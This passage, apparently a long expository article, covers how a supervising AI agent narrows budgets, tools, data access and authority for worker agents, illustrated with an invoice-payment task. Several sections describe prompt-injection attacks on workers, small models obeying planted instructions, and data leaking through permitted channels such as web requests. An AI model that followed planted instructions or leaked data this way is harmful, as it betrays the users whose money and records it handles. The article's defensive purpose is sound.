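# Nested sub-contracts for delegated AI agents: how a supervisor narrows budgets, tools, context and outputs for each worker

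## What a sub-contract contains

A nested sub-contract sets the terms on which one AI agent hands part of a task to another. It specifies what the second agent must deliver, which tools it may use, what information it may see and how much it may spend. The delegating agent works under terms set by a person, and it has to keep the new terms within those. If it does this badly, a limit the person cared about can be lost before it reaches the last agent. Two agents can also each keep to their own terms but together do something nobody allowed.

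### Agents, tools and tokens

The agents run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) describes how such a model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names an operation, such as sending an email, and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes its next step. The sequence of calls is not fixed in advance because it depends on what the model reads along the way. Some of that text, such as a retrieved document or a message from another agent, may come from people the user has no reason to trust.

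Models read and write text in tokens, fragments of about a word or less, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It fills up as an agent works, because an agent that has made forty tool calls may still have all forty results in its context. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes software for running such agents that checks the available space before each request to the model. The software estimates the room left after setting aside space for the answer. If the text is too long, the software compresses it, then summarises more heavily, then moves material out to files, and returns an error if the request still does not fit.

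A full context window is one reason to divide a task. A supervisor is an agent that splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents. A worker is an agent that carries out one of those parts, and it may supervise workers of its own. Much of the literature uses the terms "orchestrator" and "sub-agent" instead. In *Linglong Agent Service*, the supervisor is an ordinary agent that calls other agents the way it calls tools, and each of them has its own model, tool set and context. A worker can read a hundred pages and send back one, which saves room in the supervisor's window but may leave out an important detail. A handoff is the message or call that passes work from the supervisor to a worker.

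The supervisor does not have to be a model. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a tax task, similar to the example below, among several workers and puts deterministic code in charge of them. The code keeps separate ledgers of open and finished subtasks, dispatches work in a fixed order, validates each structured record the workers return, and retries failures up to a set number of times. Only the workers call a model. This is possible because the designers knew the order of the subtasks in advance. When the order is not known, most current agent systems use a language model to decide how to split the work and on what terms.

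### Two older ideas

Contracts between programs are about four decades older than agents of this kind. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes networks of processors, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem. A processor with a task to delegate announces it, idle processors bid, and the announcer, now called the "manager", awards the contract to a bidder it finds suitable. The contractor may divide its task and award the pieces to others, becoming the manager of those subcontracts. Its record of a contract lists the subcontracts and, for each one, which others must finish first. If a manager terminates a contract, the contractor also terminates every outstanding subcontract under it.

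Smith's contract record has no field for a spending limit or for things the contractor must not do. There was little need for either, since all the processors were working on one solution. In *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments* (1993), Kraus dropped the assumption of a shared goal and considered self-interested agents that nobody supervises closely. One of her solutions is to pay the contracted agent only if it delivers the required outcome, so the contract depends mostly on how that outcome is defined.

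The other precedent comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its design principles, meaning that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Levchenko's university lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page. The reasons it gives apply almost unchanged to agents. Fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and they leave fewer programs to audit if a question of misuse comes up later.

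The same page recommends fail-safe defaults, which means refusing whatever nobody has expressly permitted. If the designer forgets to permit something, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon complains, whereas a system that allows access by default will let through anything the designer forgot to forbid, quite possibly without anyone noticing. A tool allowlist applies this principle to agents by naming the tools a worker may call, with any limits on their arguments, and the system refuses all other calls.

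### Seven parts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, take the contract from Smith and add bounds to it. Smith's protocol settles who should do a task; they want to settle how much the task may consume, for how long, and when it has to stop. Their contract is a list of seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

- I, the inputs: the form of what the agent receives, with rules for validating it. A code-review agent might receive the name of a repository and the number of a proposed change, which must be greater than zero.
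- O, the outputs: the fields and types that the result must have (its output schema), its format and a minimum quality. The reviewer might have to return a summary, a list of issues and a yes or no, with at least 80% of the issues correctly identified.
- S, the skills: the tools, functions and fields of knowledge the agent may draw on. An agent under contract for data analysis may not call a payment service, even if the connection exists.
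- R, the resources: a budget in several units at once, for instance 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and five dollars.
- T, the time: a starting moment and a duration. A deadline is the one added to the other.
- Φ, the success criteria: measurable conditions φᵢ, each with a weight wᵢ. The agent has fulfilled the contract when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least a threshold θ.
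- Ψ, the termination conditions: events that end the contract whether or not the work has succeeded. Any single resource running out is enough, as is the end of the allotted time, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error.

Inputs and resources are easy to confuse. An agent may use a large budget to reason about three lines of text, or very little to convert a long file. Ye and Tan open with a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and cost the team $47,000. Of the items in the list, R and Ψ were missing.

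Other designs divide the contract differently. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) use four parts: instructions, a context that includes the budget, tools, and the choice of model, which Ye and Tan's tuple omits. In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also record the exact versions of the models, policies and data in the contract, so that someone can later reconstruct the run. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would add how often the worker reports progress and which certificates prove that it can do the job. The seven parts are a good common core, but a designer will probably need one or two more.

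### The invoice task

A finance officer asks an agent to match 40 supplier invoices to their purchase orders and draft a payment batch, the file that would instruct the bank to pay. The agents may not pay anything until a person has approved the batch. They must flag any supplier the company owes more than €10,000 in total, and they may share bank details only with the finance team. The whole job may use up to 300,000 tokens, 60 tool calls and 30 minutes.

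Six tools are available. `read_invoices` and `read_orders` fetch several documents at a time. `check_anomalies` looks for duplicates and odd amounts, `draft_batch` writes the draft, `email_supplier` sends a message outside the company, and `issue_payment` moves money. All this together is the global contract, which is the goal, limits and required result the user sets for the whole task.

Much of it fits directly into the seven parts. The documents are I, the draft batch and flags are O, the tools are S, and the numbers go into R and T. The officer's three limits fit less well.

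If the flagging rule is a success criterion, the agents can fulfil the contract without flagging anybody, because Φ is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.6 for matching, 0.3 for the draft and 0.1 for the flags, matching and the draft are enough to reach a threshold of 0.9. A rule that the user wants followed without exception needs either a threshold so high that every condition must hold, or a place outside the sum. The approval rule makes issue_payment a reserved action, one that the user has withheld until some condition is met. A plain list of skills can only include a tool or leave it out, so it can't express "only after approval". Ye and Tan list contracts that specify when a person must approve among their future extensions. The contract also has no dedicated part for saying whom an agent may give the bank details to, since I covers what the agent receives.

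### From one contract to four

The supervisor must derive each worker's sub-contract from its own contract. Ye and Tan regard this as a separate skill, since an agent that cannot reason about contracts cannot delegate well. The supervisor first splits the task, then specifies each result, lists the tools and data each result requires, reserves a budget, checks the full set of sub-contracts against the global contract, and issues them.

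*Splitting.* Tomašev and colleagues propose weighing how critical and complex each part is, and what resources it needs, before deciding which parts can run in parallel. Talluri and colleagues have a simpler rule that only read-only workers may run in parallel. Matching invoices to orders only involves reading, so the supervisor can give two matchers 20 invoices each. A checker runs after them because it sends emails and needs both their lists, and a drafter runs last. The checker must also apply the €10,000 rule, because a supplier's invoices may be divided between the matchers, and then neither would see the supplier's total.

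*Fixing the results.* Each matcher must return 20 rows, one per invoice, with the invoice number, the supplier, the amount, the order number and whether the invoice and order agree. The contract should define "agree" by stating how far an invoice may differ from its order, down to the cent if necessary. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in a contract for a search for solar-cell materials. The request asks for a certain physical property "near" 1.3 electronvolts, and the contract defines "near" as a tolerance of 0.1, which a program needs to score the answer.

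*Tools and data.* The supervisor applies least privilege. The matchers get only the two reading tools, and each may fetch only its own 20 invoices and the corresponding orders. These records are the matcher's context scope, meaning the part of the supervisor's information and files that it may see. The matchers will see the bank details on invoices, but neither can send anything outside, and the rows they return have no field for an account number. Because the checker can write to suppliers, it works from the rows and never opens an invoice. The drafter gets only draft_batch, which fills in the account numbers from the company's own records and delivers the file to the finance team.

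No worker gets issue_payment. Under fail-safe defaults, leaving it out of the contracts is enough to deny it. The materials contract likewise lists permission to write a report but not to publish one, so an attempt to publish is refused. A worker may need something partway through that its contract lacks. For example, a matcher might find an invoice with no order and need to ask the supplier about it. In Liu and colleagues' design, the runtime records the unmet need and derives a contract for a new worker rather than giving the matcher an email tool. The new contract goes through the same checks as the others. In the invoice task, the checker already covers this case, so the matcher reports the row as unmatched.

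*Budget.* Ye and Tan suggest dividing a budget in proportion to each part's estimated difficulty, or equally if nobody can estimate it, or by letting workers make requests under a cap. They also hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. Some unexpected costs are unavoidable because a model call's token count is known only after the call ends. The invoice supervisor keeps 15% of its tokens (45,000) and 10% of its calls (6). The matchers get equal shares because their halves are alike, and the checker gets the most because following up on discrepancies is the least predictable part of the job.

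*Checking the set.* So far the supervisor has looked at one worker at a time. Liu and colleagues say that approving each piece separately is necessary but insufficient, because a sequence of steps can break a rule that each step obeys on its own. Their examples of rules for the whole sequence include a ban on reading something and then publishing it, and a requirement for human approval before anything irreversible. They also describe a dry run, which works out the sequence, expected cost and required approvals without touching any outside system.

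In the invoice example, every task the officer asked for has an owner, including the matching, the flags and the draft. No worker holds a tool that the global contract withholds. The matchers can see bank details and the checker can write to outsiders, but no worker can do both. This separation is enough as long as the matchers' rows leave out the account numbers. The workers' shares of tokens and calls add up exactly to the limits. The matchers run in parallel, so their ten minutes count only once and the workers need 25 of the 30 minutes allowed.

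*Issuing.* In Ye and Tan's scheme a contract starts as a draft. Activating it reserves the resources and starts the monitoring, and from then on it can end in only one of four ways: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The supervisor activates the two matchers' contracts at once. The checker's waits for both lists, just as a subcontract in Smith's protocol waits for its predecessors. This is the full set:

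| Agent | Work and result | Tools | May see | Tokens | Calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher A | Match invoices 1–20; return 20 rows | read_invoices, read_orders | Its 20 invoices and their orders | 60,000 | 15 | 10, in parallel with B |
| Matcher B | Match invoices 21–40; return 20 rows | read_invoices, read_orders | Its 20 invoices and their orders | 60,000 | 15 | 10, in parallel with A |
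| Checker | Find anomalies, query suppliers, flag totals over €10,000 | check_anomalies, email_supplier | Both sets of rows, without bank details | 90,000 | 18 | 10, after A and B |
| Drafter | Draft the payment batch for approval | draft_batch | The checked rows and flags | 45,000 | 6 | 5, after the checker |
| Supervisor | Split, check and assemble; answer to the user | None during matching, checking and drafting | Everything it hands on or gets back | 45,000 | 6 | 5 left over |
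| Total | | issue_payment withheld until approval | | 300,000 | 60 | 30 |

A worker receives its sub-contract as a prompt, not as a table like this one. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) prints its worker prompt template, and most of the parts match the table. The template gives the worker's progress, with the remaining steps and a budget warning, then the assigned task, the context (including the user's original question), the available tools and their arguments, and the worker's own notes so far. The worker can report that it has finished, ask for a different task or different resources, or recommend giving up on the current path. It should request more budget before it runs out, and it must quote the relevant tool outputs word for word, without adding conclusions.

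A limit stated only in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Ye and Tan treat a budget stated this way as best effort and add an external monitor that halts the agent when it exceeds the budget. Muruaga goes further and gives the agent no control over its ceilings, which software tracks from the start of the session. On this view, an instruction to ask before deleting is no substitute for a gate that the model cannot bypass. A reference monitor is software outside the agents that checks every action before it takes effect, and most of the designs with formal guarantees assume something like it.

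Designers disagree about what a set of sub-contracts must satisfy before anyone should rely on it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concentrate on narrowing, which security papers call attenuation: a supervisor may pass on part of the authority that came down from the user, and a sub-contract permits nothing its parent forbids. Talluri and colleagues, like Ye and Tan, treat budget conservation as central, meaning that a supervisor and all its workers together may not spend more than the supervisor's own budget. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and would keep splitting a task until its parts meet that standard. Designers concerned about drift, in which a limit weakens or disappears as agents restate a task and hand it on, want each action checked against the user's original request, regardless of how the supervisor restated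 it. Muruaga wants to close loopholes that let agents satisfy every sub-contract as written while breaking the global contract, and would block combinations such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, even when each action is allowed on its own.

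## The case for authority that can only shrink

Supporters of narrowing expect that some worker will eventually try something it shouldn't. It may misunderstand its task or obey an instruction that a stranger planted in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. Supporters want a reference monitor to guarantee that no worker can do anything its supervisor could not, so that they don't have to predict which worker will go wrong. The user could then work out the worst case from the original contract before the first worker starts.

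Asking the models to behave gives no such guarantee. *DelegateGuard* describes a test in which two small open models, acting as workers, read planted instructions in 45 runs each. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 runs and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. A stronger model would probably refuse more often, but its refusal rate could change with the next model or prompt. The reference monitor in the same test, which took one or two microseconds per check, stopped all of these proposals. Any correct monitor would have done the same, because each proposal exceeded the worker's grant or relied on a grant that the user had cancelled.

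### The confused deputy

The standard example of misused authority predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff let it write to any file in its own directory, where the company kept its billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

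Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works well. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the list of those keeps growing. Refusing the whole directory would block users who have legitimate access to it. The underlying problem is that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer must give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it.

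A model that reads invoices is in a worse position than the compiler. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not separate instructions from data. Suppose a supplier's name in a matcher's row includes a request to send the other suppliers' prices to a certain address. If the checker complied, it would be using email authority granted by the finance officer to follow the supplier's instructions.

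Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that narrowing rules out the confused deputy, since a deputy can never exceed its caller's authority. Narrowing would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics, which the customer had no right to touch. It does less against the supplier. The chain of delegation runs from the officer to the supervisor to the checker, and all three may email suppliers. The supplier is outside that chain, so its lack of authority doesn't restrict the checker. The supplier can still mislead the checker, though narrowing limits what the checker can then do.

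### Capabilities and macaroons

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) bases a model of programming on capabilities, in which one component can affect another only if it holds a reference to that component. If Alice wants Bob to work with Carol, she passes him a reference to Carol. A plain reference would let Bob use everything Carol offers, permanently. Alice can instead give him a reference to a small go-between that forwards some messages and drops the rest. Miller contrasts this with ordinary operating systems, where even a game of solitaire runs with the full authority of the person who opened it.

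In the invoice task, the go-between could be a version of `read_invoices` that accepts only invoices 1 to 20. Matcher A would never have access to the full tool, so it could not fetch invoice 21 even if text it read instructed it to.

References of this kind work inside one system. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, get a similar effect with a credential that travels between services. The service that owns the data keeps a secret key K. It issues a credential with a random identifier n and the signature

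s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. A holder who wants to pass on less authority adds a condition c₁, called a caveat, and computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

The holder then hands over n, c₁ and s₁ but keeps s₀. The recipient can add another condition in the same way, with s₁ as the key, but can't remove c₁, because that would require s₀. When someone presents the credential, the service recomputes the chain from K and tests every condition against the request.

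A supervisor with a credential for all 40 invoices can add the condition "invoice number at most 20" before passing it to Matcher A, without contacting the invoice service. If Matcher A then adds "invoice number at most 40", it still can't access invoices above 20 because both conditions apply.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a different service. For example, a caveat could express the officer's approval rule by making a credential for `issue_payment` work only with proof from an approval service that a person has approved the batch.

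Birgisson and colleagues claim no real advantage for macaroons over older public-key systems except speed and ease of adoption. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it within its conditions. This is a particular risk for agents if the credential appears in text that the model reads and might repeat.

Many web services use the OAuth standard for delegated access, but OAuth does not require permissions to narrow along a chain of delegation. When a program exchanges one access token for another, it requests the permissions it wants, and Tallam points out that it may receive more than an intermediary in the chain held.

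### The narrowing rule

*DelegateGuard* keeps its grants in a table inside the monitor and ties each grant to a named holder. When a supervisor requests a narrower grant for a worker, the monitor compares five fields with those of the supervisor's own grant, the parent. The purpose must be the same as the parent's or fall under it. The data labels, operations and destinations must each be a subset of the parent's. The remaining depth, which is the number of further handoffs allowed, must be smaller than the parent's. The monitor also rejects the request if the parent's depth is already zero or if someone has revoked the parent.

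Here is how the checker's sub-contract might look in this form:

| Field | Test | Supervisor | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Same or beneath | invoices | invoices/check |
| Data labels | Subset | rows, orders, bank details | rows |
| Operations | Subset | read, analyse, draft, send, delegate | analyse, send |
| Destinations | Subset | finance team, supervisor, supplier addresses on file | supervisor, supplier addresses on file |
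| Remaining depth | Smaller | 1 | 0 |

The monitor allows this request because the checker's grant passes all five tests. Suppose the supervisor instead requests a checker that may also write to an address printed on one of the invoices. That address is not among the supervisor's own destinations, so the monitor refuses to create the grant and the checker never starts. The monitor can do this without determining whether the supervisor made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

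It checks again whenever a worker acts. The worker must be the grant's holder, and the action's purpose, operation, labels and destination must all fall within the grant. Every grant further up the chain must also still be active. If the officer cancels the job, a checker waiting in a queue can't start later and send its emails.

The extra fields have a modest advantage over a tool allowlist. In tests with 26 attacks, most of them designed to stay within a worker's granted authority, the monitor and a simple list of permitted destinations each leaked three times. The monitor also blocked ten further attempts that the list allowed. In five, a worker tried to act after cancellation, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The researchers built these ten cases around information the list lacks, so the result shows that the extra fields work, but not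 how often real workers would need them.

### Why authority cannot grow along a chain

Let the user's original grant be g₀, and let the grants that follow from it, one per handoff, be g₁, g₂, …, gₖ. The claim is that g₀ permits everything gₖ permits.

g₀ permits everything gₖ permits, for a chain of any length. With no handoffs, k is 0 and the two grants are the same. Suppose the claim holds for gₖ₋₁. The monitor created gₖ only after checking that its labels, operations and destinations were subsets of those in gₖ₋₁, so they are also subsets of those in g₀. Purposes behave the same way, because anything beneath "invoices/check" is also beneath "invoices". The depth is a whole number that falls by at least one at each handoff, so a chain that starts at depth d has at most d handoffs. The monitor lets an action through only if an active grant covers it, so every action it allows lies within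 g₀.

Each check compares only two grants, yet the result covers every worker in the tree, including workers that nobody planned for. This is the strongest argument for the approach. The proof rests on several assumptions, however:

- The original grant is right. *DelegateGuard* relies on a trusted component to turn the user's task into a grant. With a tight grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. After the researchers added one external address "for convenience", 30 did.
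- Every action passes through the monitor. A worker that can open its own network connection is outside the proof.
- No agent can forge a grant or change the monitor's records.
- The data labels are true. The software that fetches a document attaches its labels, and they must survive summarising and rewriting. If a worker may declare its own labels, it can simply declare none.
- Grants do not widen after the monitor creates them.

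The last assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system for running agents at Amazon, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They assume that an attack succeeds and the model does whatever the planted text tells it to do, and they prove limits on what it can then reach. When one agent creates another, the new agent's grant can't exceed its parent's. The obvious extension of this limit to the whole tree is false, because each child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the code store, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The theorem they proved for the whole tree adds these branches at every level.

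Grants in L3M can also change after the handoff. An agent higher up the tree may give a worker new authority, which the system checks against the authority of the agent issuing it. If that agent is the worker's grandparent, the worker can end up with authority its immediate supervisor lacks. A person can also widen a grant, and the theorem doesn't cover what follows. The rule that no worker can do what its supervisor could not is therefore guaranteed only at the moment of the handoff, and later limits come from further up the tree.

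### Refuse the request or cut it down

A supervisor may ask for more than it has. Eisenach and colleagues have their system refuse the whole request and never trim it. Tallam's architecture includes an operation called "Narrow", which lets an agent continue with a smaller set of capabilities. If a tool comes with broader permissions than the current step needs, for instance, the system removes the surplus for that call. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the capability sets along its chain,

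K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ,

leaving out any capability that has expired. Something that appears at only one level has no effect. Tallam does not trim everything, and rejects as malformed any policy rule that would give a child more than its parent.

Refusing an excessive request and trimming it both keep the worker within bounds, but trimming can leave the worker with instructions it can't carry out. Suppose the supervisor asks for a drafter with `draft_batch` and `issue_payment`, and instructs it to draft the batch and pay it. If the system refuses, the supervisor finds out before the drafter uses any tokens that its plan includes a step it can't delegate. If the system trims the request, the drafter starts without the payment tool while its instructions still tell it to pay. It may waste its budget trying, or report a payment that never happened.

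Refusing a request for too much authority seems better at the handoff, when replanning takes little work. Reducing the authority makes more sense for an agent that is already running, because stopping it would throw away finished work. The system should then tell the agent what authority it has lost.

A refusal does not always lead to a better request. In *DelegateGuard*'s longer tests, the model received the reason for each denial and had one chance to change its plan. In one email task, it repeated its request to send the data to a forbidden address, and the monitor refused again.

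### Conditions, depth and approvers

A grant can set conditions as well as list what an agent may do. *Overlaying Governance* distinguishes six types of delegation. Full delegation lets an agent act for the user without limits, while scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources. Conditional delegation holds only while some fact is true, such as the agent running inside the company network. Temporal delegation is conditional delegation where the condition is a start or end time. Depth-limited delegation allows up to K further handoffs, so K = 0 forbids any. Group delegation needs several approvers, such as two of three managers.

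One delegation can combine several types. The checker's delegation is scoped to two tools, begins only when both matchers' lists have arrived, ends after ten minutes and has K = 0. A company that requires two signatures on payments would add group delegation for `issue_payment`. Times narrow the same way sets do, and Tallam requires every delegation to expire no later than the one above it.

*Overlaying Governance* stores delegations as links in a graph and tests their conditions each time an agent makes a request. An agent may open a document only if a chain of valid links leads back to a person who may open it and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. The graph can express a small depth limit with one extra relation for each permitted handoff, but it can't count approvers, so a separate trusted program has to confirm the approvals before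 anyone adds the link. In the largest benchmark, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took under seven milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the average check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents.

### What counts as narrower

The monitor needs a test for "narrower" that a program can run. This is easy for numbers and lists of names. It is harder to decide whether "suppliers with a disputed invoice" falls within "suppliers with an overdue invoice", since the answer depends on the company's records and may be different tomorrow. *Overlaying Governance* accepts that what counts as narrower varies by domain and leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy.

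Simple orderings are easy to compute but can miss important differences. *DelegateGuard* decides whether one purpose falls under another by comparing the start of the text, so "invoices/pay-everyone" would count as part of "invoices". Attackers who exploited this in the tests gained nothing, but only because the restrictions on labels and destinations still held. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, ranks access to each resource as none, read, write or admin, and proves that an add-on for an agent can't gain authority beyond what its declared capabilities lead to. A program can compare these four levels instantly, but they are too coarse to separate an email to a supplier on file from an email to a stranger.

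Macaroons avoid the comparison because the service tests each request against all the caveats, so nobody has to check whether a new caveat is narrower than the old ones. The same approach would work for disputed and overdue invoices if the monitor checked each email against both conditions. The drawback is that nobody notices a badly written sub-contract until the worker tries to act and fails.

Lists of tool names can be easy to compare, but a name doesn't show everything a tool can do. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has each tool declare the form of its inputs and outputs. As Bhardwaj notes, it does not require tools to declare what they can affect, so a tool described as searching files might also run arbitrary commands. An allowlist that includes such a tool would permit much more than the list's author intended.

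### Shell tools and risk tiers

A shell makes this problem unavoidable because it runs whatever command it receives. Depending on how the operator set it up, a shell can read and delete files, send messages and start other programs. A supervisor with `read_invoices` and a shell could give a worker only the shell. The worker would then have fewer tools than the supervisor but almost the same power.

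Eisenach and colleagues sort tools into four tiers by what they can affect and whether the system can undo it, rather than comparing the shell with other tools. "Jail" tools only read. "Tame" tools make changes the system can reverse. With "feral" tools, the system can restore the agent's own state, but outsiders may already have seen the effect. "Wild" tools do things nobody can undo. A tool also counts as tame, even if its effects are permanent, when its credential limits everything it can reach. For this reason, fetching a web page from a named list of sites is tame.

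The ordinary shell tool in L3M has no network access, but it counts as wild because its effects are neither reversible nor limited in advance. By default, a second model reviews every call and may suggest a safer tool, such as a file search in place of a shell command that searches files. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. If no person is present, the call is refused by default. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra precaution, since both the reviewer and the person can be wrong. Their confinement argument does not cover a separate shell that has no sandbox.

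The tiers alone would not protect the officer's approval rule. If the credential for `issue_payment` allowed payments only to the 40 suppliers, the tool would count as tame because its reach was limited in advance. The payment would still be irreversible and the officer would still want to approve it, so a reserved action needs its own condition regardless of its tier.

### Requests that carry data out

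Fetching a web page also sends information to the site's owner. A worker can put a bank account number in the address it requests, and the owner can read it in the server's logs. Limiting the worker to named sites leaves fewer possible recipients, but each of those sites can still receive the account number.

*DelegateGuard* includes a short proof that this weakness is general. The proof covers any monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and to which destination, but never the content or its length. If such a monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also permit one containing a secret, because the two can have the same holder, purpose, labels and destination. The longer tests showed the same weakness. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it, all 9 in a code-review task where the worker's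 legitimate output was a publicly visible comment.

The checker has the same problem because it writes to suppliers. All the rows carry the same label, so it could tell one supplier what another charges. Giving each supplier its own label and each email its own grant would prevent this, as long as the labels were accurate. A monitor could inspect the content instead, but in the same experiments, one that blocked every message containing the secret also blocked four of five legitimate ones.

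A different remedy is to keep private data away from the agent that has network access. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent with no network and a researcher with no private files, which communicate only by messages. Let S be the private data, M the messages from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information available. If the researcher learns about S only through M, and M is always exactly k bytes long, then

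I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first term is how much information about the private data leaks. It can't exceed what the messages contain, however many web pages the researcher fetches. The bound fails if the length or timing of the messages also conveys information, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on k.

The invoice contracts already use a split like this, with the matchers' rows as the messages. If the supplier field accepts free text, a misled matcher could still write a bank account number there. Supplier codes from a fixed list would leave much less room for that. The narrowing rule doesn't require such a split. It would also allow a checker with access to the bank details, because the supervisor holds both that label and the suppliers' addresses, and the rule tests each field separately rather than the combination.

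### Too little authority, and too much in total

A sub-contract with no tools and no data passes every subset test. So does one that gives a matcher `read_invoices` but not `read_orders`, which leaves it nothing to compare the invoices with. *DelegateGuard* reports that when the original grant omitted permission to transmit, the monitor stopped all 45 attacks but also all 45 legitimate tasks.

A complete test would need a lower limit as well as an upper one:

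what the task requires ⊆ what the worker gets ⊆ what the supervisor has.

Software can check the right-hand side without understanding the task. Checking the left-hand side requires working out what the task needs, and in most agent systems the supervisor's language model does this. If the task requires something the supervisor lacks, no sub-contract can satisfy both sides, and the supervisor has to go back to the user.

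Subset tests also treat authority as something agents can share without using it up. Two workers can both hold permission to read an invoice, but tokens used by one worker are no longer available to the others. If the supervisor gave each of its four workers its own full limit of 300,000 tokens, every sub-contract would pass because none exceeds that limit. Together the workers could then use four times what the officer allowed, which is why L3M lends each child part of its parent's allowance instead of copying the whole allowance.

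## The case for budgets that must add up

A supervisor can overspend even if no worker gets its full limit, since three workers with 120,000 tokens each could together use 360,000, well over the officer's 300,000. Supporters of budget conservation therefore add a test that covers the whole set of sub-contracts. When a supervisor with budget B spends c itself and gives its n workers budgets b₁ to bₙ,

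c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

must hold for every resource in the contract. The finance officer gets one bill and has little reason to care which agent ran it up. If the test holds and every agent keeps to its own budget, the officer knows the most the bill can come to before the first worker starts.

The supervisor's own spending, c, is easy to forget, but Talluri and colleagues' proof only works once they include it. They begin with the workers' budgets alone and get a bound of B + c, because the workers may use up all of B while the supervisor spends c on top.

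Each supervisor has to check only its own workers. Workers that don't delegate spend at most their own budgets, so their supervisor's whole branch spends at most c plus those budgets, which is within B. The same argument then applies one level up. If the checker split its 90,000 tokens among three helpers, it would run the test on the 90,000, and the officer's total would not change.

### Tokens add, minutes may not

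How a resource adds up depends on whether the workers run one after another or side by side:

| Resource | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, calls, money | Add | Add |
| Elapsed time | Add | Take the largest |
| Peak memory | Take the largest | Add |

The invoice workers' total of 25 minutes is max(10, 10) + 10 + 5, since the first two run at the same time. A bigger job takes as long as its longest chain of workers in which each must wait for the one before. Memory adds up across workers that run at the same time, but a later worker can reuse what an earlier one has released. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes, and memory is among the resources it budgets.

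Talluri and colleagues add up workers' seconds even when the workers run in parallel. This is safe, because the sum is never less than the real elapsed time, but it can reject good plans. The invoice workers' minutes add up to 35, so their plan would fail the check even though it finishes in 25 minutes, within the 30 allowed.

### Dividing the budget

After its reserve, the invoice supervisor has 255,000 tokens to hand out. In Ye and Tan's proportional method, a worker j whose part has the difficulty weight wⱼ gets

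bⱼ = (wⱼ / sum of all weights) × (B − reserve).

Weights of 4 for each of the two matchers, 6 for the checker and 3 for the drafter add up to 17. Each unit of weight is worth 15,000 tokens, so in the invoice table each matcher gets 60,000 tokens, the checker 90,000 and the drafter 45,000. The same weights would give the drafter nine or ten of the 54 available tool calls, although it only has to write one file. For calls, the table instead uses weights of 5 for each matcher, 6 for the checker and 2 for the drafter. A supervisor will usually need separate weights for each resource.

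Equal allocation would give every worker 63,750 tokens. The drafter would have 18,750 more than planned and the checker 26,250 fewer. If the workers requested their own budgets instead, the cap would matter, because each worker has an incentive to ask for too much.

All three methods rely on guesses, so Ye and Tan also let unspent budget return to a common pool:

pool = reserve + sum of (bⱼ − cⱼ) over the finished workers,

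where cⱼ is what worker j actually used. If the matchers use 48,000 and 52,000 tokens, 20,000 come back and the pool grows to 65,000, less whatever the supervisor has spent. The supervisor could then top up the checker if the suppliers' replies turn out to be long. The officer's total stays the same, because the top-up comes out of tokens that the supervisor already had. Saved minutes are harder to reuse. If Matcher A finishes in four minutes and Matcher B takes ten, the checker still can't start until the tenth minute.

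### Checking the plan before anyone starts

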